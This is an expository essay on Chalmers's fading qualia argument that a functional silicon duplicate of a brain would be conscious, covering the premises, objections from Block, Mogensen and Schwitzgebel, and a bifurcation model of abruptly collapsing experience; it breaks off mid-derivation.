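# The fading qualia argument for organizational invariance

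## What the argument is meant to prove

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment about which physical systems can have conscious experience. David Chalmers used it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) to defend the view that a system has experience because of how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. If he is right, a silicon copy of a human brain that reproduced the brain's causal workings closely enough would be as conscious as the original. Chalmers supposes that the copy is not conscious, imagines a series of subjects with more and more of their neurons replaced by chips, and argues that the subjects in the middle would be too strange to believe in.

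Here, "experience" means only the felt quality of a mental state, such as the way red looks to someone seeing a ripe tomato. Her ability to tell the tomato from the leaves around it, reach for it, and say that it is red is not part of experience in this sense. Philosophers call these felt qualities *qualia*. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers calls a creature conscious when there is "something it is like" to be it, and he applies the same test to single mental states. Ned Block includes among qualia the ways it feels to see, hear, smell, and have a pain, and remarks in *Qualia* (1995) that hardly anyone could deny that qualia in this sense exist. The dispute is over whether one can capture them completely in other terms, for instance by listing what causes them and what they cause a person to think and do.

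Most parties to the debate accept that experience depends on the physical world in some lawful way. The fading qualia argument is about which physical properties of a brain bring experience with them. Some have proposed its biochemistry and some its quantum mechanics, and Chalmers proposes its causal organization. He separates this question from that of how strong the laws are, meaning whether a brain like ours could have existed without any experience or whether that would be as absurd as a four-sided triangle.

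### Functional organization and the invariance principle

Chalmers specifies a functional organization by giving only the number of components, the number of possible states for each, and a set of rules. The rules determine how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' states. The specification leaves open what the components are and what their states consist of.

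One example is a counter that rings a bell at every fourth press of a button. It has two components, A and B, each with two states, 0 and 1. Every press changes A's state. A press changes B's state only if A was at 1 just before, and it rings the bell only if both were at 1.

| A before the press | B before the press | A after | B after | Bell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | silent |
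| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | rings |

A carpenter could build this from two wooden levers, with "up" for 1 and "down" for 0, and a catch that lets one lever move the other. An engineer could build it from two transistor circuits, with a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Both devices realize the same functional organization, because one can pair levers with circuits and positions with voltages so that every row of the table holds of both. The rows also have to hold as conditionals, since Block insists in *Troubles with Functionalism* that a system's organization at a given time includes what it would have done had its state or input been different. A recording of a bell that happened to play at the right moments would therefore not be a counter.

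Any system has many organizations, because one can divide it into parts more or less finely. Describing a brain as two interacting hemispheres, for example, captures very little about it. Chalmers's principle concerns organization "at a fine enough grain", meaning a level of detail that determines all of the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. In the counter, a description of A alone is too coarse, because when A is at 1, the next press sometimes rings the bell and sometimes doesn't. For the brain, he uses individual neurons as his working example and allows that a coarser level might do. Philosophers dispute whether behaviour is the right standard for choosing the level.

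Chalmers also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question. Two counters can obey the same table and still differ at a given moment if someone has pressed one of them twice and the other not at all. Without this requirement, he notes, a sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization while not sharing his experiences. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they have the same organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states.

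The principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to the original's, meaning that they feel exactly the same.

The principle of organizational invariance is a conditional claim, and it does not say that a silicon isomorph of a human brain could exist. Andreas Mogensen, who criticizes the argument in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), targets only the conditional. He points out that discovering that the laws of nature allow no isomorphs of conscious brains except ones built from neurons, glia and the like would not refute the principle. Chalmers says the same about chips. If no chip could do a neuron's job, perhaps because what neurons do is uncomputable, the principle would not apply to silicon systems.

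### The sense in which an unconscious copy is impossible

"Impossible" covers several different things, and the argument concerns only one of them. A married bachelor is *logically* impossible, in the broad sense that the description contradicts itself once one spells out the meanings of the words. Many philosophers hold that nobody could have been born of different parents, since a child of other parents would have been someone else; that is a claim about *metaphysical* possibility, about how things could have been given what they are. Travel faster than light involves no contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it, and so it is *nomologically* impossible. Flying from London to New York in under an hour is different again. People can't do it yet because nobody has built a fast enough plane, and no law stands in the way. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality*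 (2012) opens with these examples.)

Chalmers claims that an isomorph without experience is nomologically impossible. The relevant laws are all those that actually hold, including any that link matter to experience. An unconscious isomorph might therefore obey every law of physics and still be impossible in this sense, because it would break a law connecting organization with experience.

Chalmers finds it hard to deny that a functional isomorph with no experience is conceivable. With some further assumptions, he writes, this may show that such an isomorph is logically and perhaps even metaphysically possible. But a universe without relativity is also conceivable, and that doesn't count against the theory of relativity. Similarly, many philosophers can conceive of an exact physical duplicate of a person that is unconscious, but would still expect any actual duplicate to be conscious.

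Chalmers and Block, the argument's most famous opponent, are partly addressing different claims. Block wrote *Troubles with Functionalism* against theories that *identify* mental states with functional states. If pain just is a certain functional state, then no possible system could be in that state without pain, so one metaphysically possible exception would refute the theory. Block says explicitly that he needs only metaphysical possibility. Chalmers could accept that these theories are false and still defend organizational invariance.

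### Absent qualia, inverted qualia and the stand-off

Organizational invariance can fail in two ways. In a case of *absent qualia*, a functional isomorph of a conscious subject has no experience. In a case of *inverted qualia*, the isomorph has a different kind of experience. For example, it makes the same colour discriminations and uses the same colour words as the original subject, but ripe tomatoes give it the experience that the original subject has when looking at a clear sky.

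The usual case for absent qualia consists in describing a system so outlandish that it seems it could not be conscious. Block's is the best known. He imagines a body that looks human from the outside but has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a billion people in China, which he chose for the size of its population. Each person has a single trivial task, on the pattern of "when the current state is G and input 17 comes on, trigger output 191 and change the state to M". Satellites display the current state where everyone can see it. Between them the billion people carry out a table that describes how some actual person's inputs, inner states and outputs hang together, and for an hour the artificial body reacts to everything exactly as that person would. Block thinks there is at least a prima facie doubt whether there is anything it is like to be this system. (His citizens stand for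 rows of the table. Chalmers's own variant puts one tiny person in place of each neuron, which keeps the brain's finer structure.)

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) described a man who operates a network of water pipes in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows a rule book that tells him which valves to turn, and correct answers in Chinese come out of the pipes. Searle concluded that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that pipes, like stones, wind and toilet paper, are the wrong kind of stuff. His target was understanding, and the way mental states can be *about* things, rather than experience as such, so Chalmers extends the example when he lists it among cases of absent qualia. However, Searle left it an empirical question whether other chemistries could do what brains do, and thought it possible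 that Martians have minds even though their brains are made of something else.

Chalmers replies to both that a mass of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons seems no more likely to produce experience, "and yet it happens". Intuition is a poor guide to what the laws of nature allow, especially about consciousness.

Block anticipated this reply. He agreed that no physical mechanism looks like a plausible home for qualia, "least of all a brain". But he argued that we know we have both brains and qualia, which gives us overwhelming reason to set aside any doubt about brains, and that we have no comparable knowledge about the Chinese system. Nor can we infer from its screams and winces that it feels pain, because its builders designed it to scream and wince as we do, and that design is enough to explain the behaviour. This seems right as far as it goes. Chalmers's reply shows that the feeling of absurdity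 is weak evidence against the Chinese system having qualia, but it provides no evidence that the system has them.

On the functionalist side, the philosopher David Cole objected, in a 1994 passage that appears in the essay *Function and Phenomenology*, that supposing a system with our functional architecture but no experience already assumes that functionalism is false. Experiments offer little help either, since an isomorph gives the same answers to every question whether or not it is conscious. Chalmers set out to break this stand-off.

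Block's case rests on the principle that one should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. The fading qualia argument is meant to provide an independent reason to believe the consequence. It starts with a subject whose experience nobody doubts and moves in small steps toward the system whose experience is in doubt.

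Block himself accepted one case of gradual replacement. He imagined colonists on a distant planet whose bodies slowly exchange their atoms for tiny spaceships, which crews fly so as to imitate the atoms. He saw no reason to think the colonists would feel less pain. The electrochemistry of their synapses goes on as before, and no psychological or neurophysiological technique could reveal any difference in them. In the Chinese system, the neurophysiology is gone and only the functional pattern remains. The disagreement is therefore over whether neurophysiology matters to experience in its own right or only because it supplies the organization.

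Inverted qualia raise a separate problem. According to Block's entry on qualia, even a materialist might take them seriously, partly because experience presumably depends on brain physiology, and red things might cause the same local brain activity in one person that green things cause in another. The functionalist can answer that the two *total* brain states still differ, since one leads to saying "red" and the other to saying "green", and that the total state fixes the experience. In response, Block imagines one person over time. Surgeons fit her with devices that swap the colours, she learns to call red things "red" again while remembering that they used to look different, and then she loses that memory. She ends up functioning just as she did at the start, yet tomatoes arguably look to her the way grass once did. Block concedes that the middle stage is open to challenge, because how red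 things look might shift as her responses adapt.

The fading qualia argument does not rule out the possibility that a silicon duplicate has different experiences from the original, as Chalmers himself says. Suppose that chips gradually turned a subject's red experiences blue. A half-replaced subject would have intermediate experiences, as vivid as before and with as many distinguishable shades, so he would not be badly wrong about how rich his experience is. Organizational invariance requires the *same* experience, not just some experience, so Chalmers needs a second argument, which he calls *dancing qualia*. In it, a surgeon installs a silicon duplicate of one small neural circuit beside the original, with a switch between them. If the two circuits gave rise to different colours, flipping the switch would make the subject's experience jump between red and blue. Yet he would notice nothing,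 even while paying full attention, because his functional organization would stay the same. Chalmers finds that incredible. He admits that a few gaps remain, such as a shift between two shades too close for the subject to tell apart.

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was more powerful than the fading qualia argument, even against absent qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger. On its own, though, that argument can show only that isomorphs of conscious subjects are conscious.

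### What follows if the argument works

Chalmers calls the resulting position *nonreductive functionalism*. It holds that, as a matter of natural law, having the right functional organization is enough for experience. A system made of silicon or water pipes, or a whole population, would therefore have experience if it duplicated a conscious brain's organization. Chalmers thought that this supported some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence. On this view, a neuron's chemistry matters to experience only by helping to determine how the neuron affects its neighbours.

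Nonreductive functionalism does not say that experience is nothing but function, and Chalmers gives two reasons why the argument can't prove that it is. First, the half-replaced subjects are implausible but intelligible, so the argument gives no reason to call them contradictory. Second, the argument assumes that human brains have experience, which is a fact about the actual world. Even if the half-replaced subjects were contradictory, that would show only that *if* one system with a given organization has a certain experience, every system with that organization has it. We would still have to rely on our own case to know that at least one such system has experience.

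People who disagree about the nature of consciousness can therefore accept the position. A property dualist, who holds that experience is a further, nonphysical feature of the world, can accept it as a statement of the law that connects experience to the physical. Some physicalists, who hold that experience is itself physical, can accept it too. Chalmers is a dualist, and his case against materialism in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) includes the premise that the physical facts do not logically guarantee the facts about experience. The fading qualia argument does not depend on that case.

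Chalmers also describes organizational invariance as a constraint on a future theory of consciousness, not as the theory itself. It implies that any system with the same organization as a conscious one must be conscious too, but it doesn't specify which kinds of organization give rise to experience or what that experience is like. He presents the argument as plausible rather than as a proof, and compares its role to that of Schrödinger's cat in quantum mechanics, which refutes no interpretation outright but which every interpretation has to deal with.

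## The argument step by step

Chalmers starts by supposing that absent qualia are possible and that he has an unconscious isomorph, which he calls Robot. The two have the same organization, so something else must explain the difference in consciousness. He supposes it is the material, and gives Robot silicon chips in place of neurons. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of silicon. Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle had all discussed versions of replacing neurons with chips before 1995, and Chalmers wanted to work out what the systems between the brain and the copy would be like.

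### From the basketball game to Robot

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game. Fans are shouting around him, the place smells of junk food, his head is throbbing, and the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot is at the same game, processes the same inputs and behaves in much the same way, but by assumption it experiences nothing.

Chalmers then imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. The first is just like him except that a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers on the chip convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes how the neuron would have responded, and the result goes out in electrical and chemical form. The neighbouring neurons receive exactly what they would have received before, so the system keeps its organization.

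In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. A digital connection links the two chips, since signals between them no longer need to be converted into chemistry and back. Later systems have larger and larger blocks of silicon, which convert signals to and from chemistry only where they meet living tissue. In the last system, chips have replaced every neuron. If glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, also contribute to the organization, chips replace them too. Every system is connected to a body that supplies its inputs and carries out its movements.

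The cases form a row of separate systems, all in the same situation, with Chalmers at one end and what is in effect a copy of Robot at the other. Every system in the row is a functional isomorph of Chalmers. The row can also be pictured as surgery on a single patient, but the argument does not depend on whether the patient would remain the same person.

Joe is the system about halfway along, whose experience has degraded a good deal but not disappeared. Chalmers leaves open exactly how it has degraded. Joe's colours might have turned pale or murky, faded to the faintest red and yellow, or darkened almost to black. As a concrete example, Chalmers supposes that Joe sees a faded pink where the original subject sees bright red, hears a distant rumble where the original hears a roar, and feels the mildest twinge where the original has a headache. Many shades of red that look different to the original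 look the same to Joe. Yet Joe exclaims about the vivid uniforms, may well complain about the noise, and, if asked, will claim to see many subtly different reds.

### The premises

Chalmers does not number his premises. Spelled out, they run as follows.

1. *Absent qualia* (assumed in order to refute it). The laws of nature allow a functional isomorph of a conscious subject that has no experience.
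2. *Series.* If they do, they also allow a series of systems leading from the subject to such an isomorph, in which every system is a functional isomorph of the subject and differs from the one before by one small replacement.
3. *Fade-or-jump.* If experience disappears along the series, then either one small replacement takes a subject from vivid experience to none, or some subject in the middle has greatly reduced experience.
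4. *No-jump.* No single small replacement takes a subject from vivid experience to none.
5. *Same-judgement.* The subject in the middle, Joe, makes the same judgements about his experience as the original subject does.
6. *Rationality.* Joe is rational and his cognition is unimpaired.
7. *Coherence.* A rational, unimpaired conscious subject is not massively wrong about its own experience.
8. *Conclusion.* The laws of nature do not allow a functional isomorph of a conscious subject that has no experience.

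The argument assumes, for contradiction, that absent qualia are possible. By the series premise, there is then a row of systems with vivid experience at one end and none at the other, so experience disappears somewhere along it. By the no-jump premise, it can't disappear in one step, so by fade-or-jump the row includes Joe. Joe judges that he is seeing bright red and hearing a roar, because the original subject judges that. This judgement is true of the original subject but false of Joe, as are most of Joe's beliefs about his experience at the time. But Joe is conscious, rational and unimpaired, so by the coherence premise he can't be that wrong. This is a contradiction, so anyone who accepts premises 2 to 7 has to reject the assumption that absent qualia are possible.

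*Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks 2018), a handout for a philosophy course, gives a shorter version with two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible. The second is that fading qualia are not possible. It follows that absent qualia are not possible. In the longer list, the series, fade-or-jump and no-jump premises support the first premise, and the other three, which make the case against Joe, support the second.

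The derivation relies on two assumptions. First, the original subject has to be right about his own experience, or the fact that Joe makes the same judgements would not show that Joe is wrong. Chalmers ensures this by picking a moment at which he plainly does have rich experiences. Second, the premises about Joe have to hold for every subject that the laws of nature allow. If the coherence premise only summarized how people have turned out so far, it would not contradict the claim that a half-silicon subject *could* be massively wrong. Chalmers draws his evidence for this premise from familiar cases, but he needs it to extend to subjects like Joe, whom nobody has ever met.

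It is easier to show that the argument is valid than that its premises are true. Chalmers says he is offering a plausibility argument, and he describes two ways to resist it. An opponent can accept that a rational being might be massively mistaken about its experience, or that experience can vanish at a single step. Chalmers claims that it is more reasonable to give up absent qualia than to accept either position.

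Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident in each of premises 2 to 7. The chance that at least one is false is then at most six times 5 per cent, or 30 per cent, so to be consistent she must be at least 70 per cent confident that an unconscious isomorph is impossible. If she is only 80 per cent confident in each, the same calculation gives 120 per cent, so her confidence in the individual premises no longer sets a minimum for her confidence in the conclusion. The argument needs every premise to be very plausible to someone who has not already accepted organizational invariance.

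### Making fade-or-jump exact

The fade-or-jump premise sounds like common sense, and with one simplification it can be proved. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) numbers the systems from 0 (Chalmers) to N (Robot). The simplification is to give each system a number for how vivid its experience is, with 1 for the original subject and 0 for no experience.

Now suppose that no step in the series changes the vividness by more than some amount d. Then for any value t between 0 and 1, some system has a vividness within d of t. To find one, go along the series to the first system whose vividness is t or less. There must be one, because Robot's vividness is 0. If it is the very first system in the series, whose vividness is 1, then t is also 1 and the match is exact. Otherwise, the system just before it has a vividness above t. The two differ by at most d,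 so both are within d of t.

Here is an invented series with ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain.

| Share replaced | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vividness | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

The largest drop is 0.20, between the half-replaced system and the next, so some subject must have a vividness within 0.20 of half the original. Two do, at 0.65 and 0.45. If vividness instead stayed at 1 up to the halfway point and was 0 from then on, the largest drop would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing useful. With ten stages, some drop has to be at least 0.1, because the ten drops must add up to 1. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons replaced one at a time, every drop could be as small as one part in 10<sup>11</sup>.

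A version of the premise can be stated without numbers. If every system has vivid experience, reduced experience or none, then either some system has reduced experience or some step goes straight from vivid to none. But this version is too weak for Chalmers's argument. The only reduced subject might be one whose experience is slightly duller than normal, who is hardly "massively" wrong, or one with a last glimmer of experience, about whom it's hard to have firm views. The theorem lets us pick a subject at 0.5, who is clearly conscious and clearly mistaken. But the no-jump premise must then be stronger than it looked, because it has to exclude every large single drop, including one from 0.6 to 0. Chalmers's reason for the premise, that fundamental laws don't have such discontinuities, would cover those drops as well.

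The theorem also assumes that every system has one definite degree of vividness. If there is no fact about whether some systems are conscious, as Mogensen proposes, then the sequence of vividness values has a gap, and the reasoning fails there.

It is also not obvious that one scale can cover all of a subject's experience. Mogensen considers a series in which chips first replace all and only the neurons that encode visual information. One might expect this to produce a subject who hears the crowd perfectly well but sees nothing, though Mogensen denies that it would. A single number such as 0.6 would describe such a subject badly. But the argument does not need a single scale. If vision has its own scale and no step changes it by much, some subject along the way has half-vivid vision, while his hearing may still be intact. He insists that the uniforms look as bright as ever. The argument loses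 some force, because he is wrong about only part of his experience, whereas the original Joe is wrong about nearly all of it.

The size of a drop also depends on the scale used. If we take the tenth root of every number, a final drop from 0.001 to 0 becomes a drop from about 0.5 to 0. Replacing less of the brain at each step mostly removes this problem. Chalmers notes that one could exchange a few molecules at a time, and a loss that is continuous on one scale remains continuous under any continuous rescaling.

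### What "faded" could mean

If we treat vividness as a number, we still have to say what it measures. Chalmers's description of Joe mixes different kinds of change, the most memorable being the change from red experiences to pink ones. Schwitzgebel says it is natural to think of pink experiences as differing from red ones in content, rather than as being less experiential. Someone looking at a pink wall is no less conscious than someone looking at a red one. (Schwitzgebel does not press the point, because he thinks borderline consciousness is difficult or impossible to imagine anyway.) "Faded" could mean at least three things.

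| Meaning of "faded" | Joe at the game | Where the change leads | Is Joe wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different content | sees pink where the original sees bright red | to another experience, such as grey or black | yes |
| Fewer distinctions | sees one flat red where the original sees many shades | to a single uniform experience, then none | yes |
| Less experience of the same content | sees the same bright reds, but there is less of the experience | to none | perhaps not |

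The argument needs a kind of fading that ends in no experience at all, because that is how the series ends, and that makes Joe's judgements false. A change in the content of his experience makes them false, but it doesn't naturally end in unconsciousness. If his experience shifts from red through pink to grey, he is still having experiences throughout, and seeing black is also an experience.

Mogensen attributes to Nick Bostrom the suggestion that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original's but there is less of it, in the sense in which there is more pain when more people are in pain. Joe would then be right that he is seeing bright red. Mogensen objects that this only postpones the problem. If the quantity can shrink all the way to the end without the quality changing, then Robot is conscious too. If the quality stays the same only until the last step, then the full range of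 bright colours vanishes at that step, which looks like a jump.

Fewer distinctions is, I think the evidence suggests, the reading that serves Chalmers best.

Suppose the original subject's view of the game contains a thousand distinguishable shades and Robot's view contains none. If the number never falls by much at a time, some subject in between sees about five hundred shades while claiming to see a thousand, and the last step, from one uniform colour to nothing, is a small one. Chalmers argues similarly that if all the distinctions stayed in place and then vanished together, that would be another version of the sudden disappearance he has already rejected.

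A defender of the quantity view could still reply that the last step is tiny in the respect that matters, because hardly any experience was left to lose. The dispute is then over which features of experience must change gradually. Chalmers's argument requires brightness and richness to do so, and a smooth decline in some other measure of experience would not be enough.

### Why this is not a heap argument

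Arguments that move in small steps are often distrusted. In the ancient sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"), the premises are that a million grains of sand make a heap and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. The conclusion is that a single grain is a heap. In the parallel argument about the brain, the premises would be that Chalmers is conscious and that replacing one neuron in a conscious system always leaves a conscious system. The conclusion would be that Robot is conscious.

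Some people present neuron replacement as an induction. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), who argue in *Position* that only living, self-maintaining systems are subjects of experience, use the word "induction" for the argument against their view. In this version, replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so the person's consciousness stays the same. Surgeons repeat the process until no neurons remain. Function has survived every step, so the final silicon brain must be conscious.

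In this form the argument is weak, because negligible differences can add up. In a series of 10<sup>11</sup> steps, each could remove one part in 10<sup>11</sup> of the vividness of the subject's experience, and none would be left at the end. Bekkers and Ciaunica give roughly this reply, holding that experience begins to fade as chips replace living neurons, while behaviour stays perfect.

That is a good reply to the induction. It does not answer Chalmers, because his argument begins with Joe, a subject whose experience has faded while his behaviour has not. Chalmers never assumes that replacing one neuron in a conscious system leaves a conscious system. As Mogensen notes, he seems to allow, at least for the sake of argument, that one small replacement could take a subject from faint, badly degraded experience to none. The last step in the ten-stage series above, from 0.04 to 0, is an example.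 Chalmers rejects the subject at 0.45 because of what that subject would believe about himself, whereas the induction does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

Vagueness is still relevant to Chalmers's argument. The heap argument goes wrong because "heap" has borderline cases, and "conscious" may have them too. Mogensen accepts that Chalmers's argument doesn't have the form of a sorites, but he bases his objection on borderline cases.

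### Where the argument stops

Organizational invariance is a conditional claim, so it implies nothing about silicon brains if no chip can do a neuron's job. It also doesn't apply to a subject whom the chips leave paralysed, because he would no longer be an isomorph.

Suppose instead that a complete silicon isomorph could exist but that no one could build the hybrids in between, for example because a brain doesn't have enough room for a chip and its transducers. Mogensen mentions this possibility and sets it aside. In this case the principle does apply to Robot, but the series premise fails. Chalmers answers first that such technical obstacles are not laws of nature, and that people already have artificial arms and legs. His second answer is that a gradual series could surely connect *some* pairs of systems. An objector would then have to say that invariance holds for those pairs and fails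 for the rest, which seems arbitrary. The second answer is better, but it supports the principle for unconnected systems only by analogy.

If the argument works for silicon, it also works for stranger materials. Chalmers imagines replacing neurons one at a time with tiny people, or homunculi, who each do the job of one neuron. The result closely resembles Block's population of China. The homunculi then take over one another's tasks and keep written records of the state of each component, until one of them does all the work using marks on paper, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. If the paper system preserves the causal organization, Chalmers concludes, the same reasoning suggests that it has experiences. The homunculus would not have these experiences himself, since he only keeps the causal process going.

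Chalmers treats this as an extension of the argument, but his opponents can also use it. Someone who is more certain that marks on paper feel nothing than that the coherence premise is true can reject the premise instead of accepting the conclusion.

Chalmers needs the dancing qualia argument to show that Robot's experiences are *the same* as the original subject's. Like the fading qualia argument, it divides the replacement of the brain into stages. Chalmers wants small steps in fading qualia so that someone is bound to be in the middle, but in dancing qualia he wants steps large enough for one of them to make a noticeable difference. If the original sees red and the isomorph sees blue, he argues, ten steps that each replace a tenth of the brain cannot all be unnoticeable, because red and blue are too far apart. Two neighbouring systems must therefore have noticeably different experiences,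 and the switch between neural and silicon circuits lets one subject go back and forth between them.

The steps can't be too large either. If the switch replaced half of the brain, it might create a new person, and we wouldn't expect a new person to notice a change. Chalmers thinks that replacing 20 or 25 per cent might be acceptable. He admits that the argument has a gap for very similar shades, because the change from one to the other could be divided into steps too small to notice. If nine intermediate shades separate a dark red from a slightly darker one, and no two neighbours look different, then all ten steps could be unnoticeable.

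Chalmers also uses the dancing qualia argument against absent qualia. In this version, flipping the switch makes the subject's experience go from vivid to tepid and back without the subject noticing. He at first found this much harder to accept than Joe's case, because the change is sudden and the subject is paying attention. He kept that ranking in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) but later reversed it. Mogensen cites a footnote in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010) for the reversal.

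Both arguments depend on the idea that rational subjects can tell what their experience is like. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, tests this with a deliberately crude model. Suppose a module near the front of the brain does the introspecting and receives its input from the visual cortex at the back. Someone then alters the visual cortex so that the experience is radically different but the signals to the front are exactly the same. It is not absurd, he says, that the subject would fail to notice, so the dancing qualia argument fails. The same model applies to Joe if his visual cortex is silicon and his experience has faded.

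## Could experience vanish at a single replacement?

Someone who thinks that Robot has no experience can try to avoid the case of Joe by supposing that every system up to some point in the row has vivid experience and every later one has none. Chalmers calls this possibility *suddenly disappearing qualia*. The no-jump premise is meant to exclude it, along with any other large single drop in vividness.

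### Chalmers's reasons

Chalmers argues that if one neuron made the difference between a whole field of experience and none, a surgeon could make the experience of the uniforms, the noise and the headache come and go by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. This would be odder still if the law were that at least half of the neurons must be living. At the cut-off every remaining living neuron would be critical, so replacing one that helps to control breathing would remove the experience of colour, just as replacing one in the visual cortex would.

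Mogensen doubts that the blinking is much of an objection. He cites vision research suggesting that ordinary experience may come in discrete frames with gaps between them. If it does, everyone's experience is always going on and off, and nobody notices because nobody is conscious during the gaps. That seems a fair point against the idea that blinking is bizarre in itself. The surgeon's case is still stranger, though, because ordinary gaps would presumably accompany some change in brain activity, while the processing in her patient never changes.

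Chalmers also says that any particular cut-off, such as 50 per cent or 25 per cent, would be arbitrary. This is a weak reason on its own, because the constants of physics look arbitrary too, and physicists simply measure them. But a law of this kind might need much more than one number. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each either living or replaced, there are 2 to the power of 10<sup>11</sup> possible hybrids. If the law depends only on how many neurons are replaced, and not on which ones, the problem of the breathing neuron returns. Otherwise the law must divide the hybrids into those with experience and those without, and it is hard to see what would put the boundary where it is.

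An opponent might argue that the neuron is a natural unit, so replacing a single one could make a real difference. Chalmers answers that the critical neuron could itself be replaced a little at a time. If the subject's experience still vanished at a single step, exchanging a few molecules would remove all of it.

Chalmers's most general reason for rejecting a sudden loss is that it would require "brute discontinuities" in the laws of nature, which he says we find nowhere else. In a footnote, he considers nonlinear systems, where a tiny change in one quantity can produce a huge change in another. The dependence in these systems is still continuous, so the second quantity takes intermediate values for intermediate values of the first. Suppose that replacing one neuron takes a subject's vividness from 0.9 to 0.1 under a very steep but continuous law. If a surgeon replaced the neuron a few molecules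 at a time, the patient's vividness would at some point be about 0.5, and the patient would then have faded experience like Joe's. Chalmers adds that this sort of sensitivity usually comes from many gradual dependencies acting together, and that no combination of continuous dependencies yields a discontinuous one.

### A model in which vividness collapses

Sebastián and Martínez object to this last step in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024). They argue that the state a system settles into can change abruptly when something it depends on changes by an arbitrarily small amount, and that this state is often what matters about the system. Philosophers often assume that an abrupt change in one thing requires an abrupt change in whatever it depends on. Sebastián and Martínez write that this is strictly correct where continuous dynamical equations describe the dependence, but they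 think Chalmers's argument overlooks abrupt changes in where a system settles.

A light switch works this way. If you press it slowly, the lever gives a little and then snaps over. It passes through the halfway position as it snaps, but you can't hold it there with your finger.

Their example, as Mogensen reports it, uses an equation for the vividness H of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

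The left side is the rate at which H changes over time, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. That number has to be shifted and rescaled, because the interesting things happen when L is negative. The count also has to exclude the chips, since including them would keep it the same throughout the series.

H stays put wherever the right side is zero. One such value is H = 0. Dividing the right side by H gives the others, which satisfy H⁴ − H² − L = 0. This is a quadratic equation in H², with the solutions

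H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2

When L is between −1/4 and 0, both solutions are positive, so H has an upper and a lower resting point as well as the one at 0. Between the lower and the upper point the right side is positive and H rises. Above the upper point and below the lower one it is negative and H falls. A subject slightly disturbed from the upper point therefore drifts back to it, and a subject slightly disturbed from the lower point drifts away. As L decreases, the two points approach each other. At L = −1/4 the square root is zero and they meet at H² = 1/2, where H is about 0.71. Below that the square root has no real value, and the only resting point left is 0. (Mogensen describes the positive value as changing from stable to unstable. Strictly speaking, it stops being a resting point at all.)

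Working out how this affects the series requires a scale for L. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 0 for the intact brain and falls evenly to −0.5 for Robot.

| Share replaced | L | Vividness at which the subject settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.94 |
| 30% | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.85 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| 60% | −0.30 | 0 |

A subject with exactly half of his neurons replaced settles at a vividness of 0.71, while a subject with one more neuron replaced falls toward 0. No one in the row settles at 0.5 or 0.2. The halfway subject has lost some vividness and says that he hasn't, but his error is much milder than Joe's. The error is milder still on a different scale. If the intact brain starts at L = −0.24, its vividness is about 0.77, and it loses less than a tenth of that before the collapse.

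The model also weakens Chalmers's point about the surgeon who turns experience on and off. Once H has collapsed to near 0, putting the last neuron back raises L to −0.25 again, but H stays near 0 because values close enough to 0 return to 0 whenever L is negative. On the illustrative scale, the surgeon would have to restore practically every neuron before the patient's experience recovered.

On this view, two subjects with the same 40 per cent of their neurons replaced can differ in experience. Surgeons reached the first by starting from an intact brain, so he settles at 0.85. They reached the second by replacing 60 per cent, waiting, and then putting a third of those neurons back, so he stays near 0. The two now have the same organization and materials and differ only in their history. Unless that history left a physical trace that still affects H, experience does not depend on a person's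 present physical state, contrary to what most parties to the debate assume. In a real brain, the natural way for activity to sustain itself is for neurons to keep one another firing, but the chips reproduce that exactly, so the trace would have to be somewhere else.

### What happens during the fall

Mogensen quotes Sebastián and Martínez as writing that past the threshold the system "falls off a cliff" and experience is suddenly extinguished. He replies that H still moves continuously from a positive value to zero, and that calling the change fast or slow requires assumptions the equation doesn't supply.

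The equation itself bears him out, and rather strikingly. Write L = −1/4 − ε, where ε is a small positive number that says how far past the threshold the subject is. The equation then becomes

dH/dt = −H(ε + (H² − 1/2)²)

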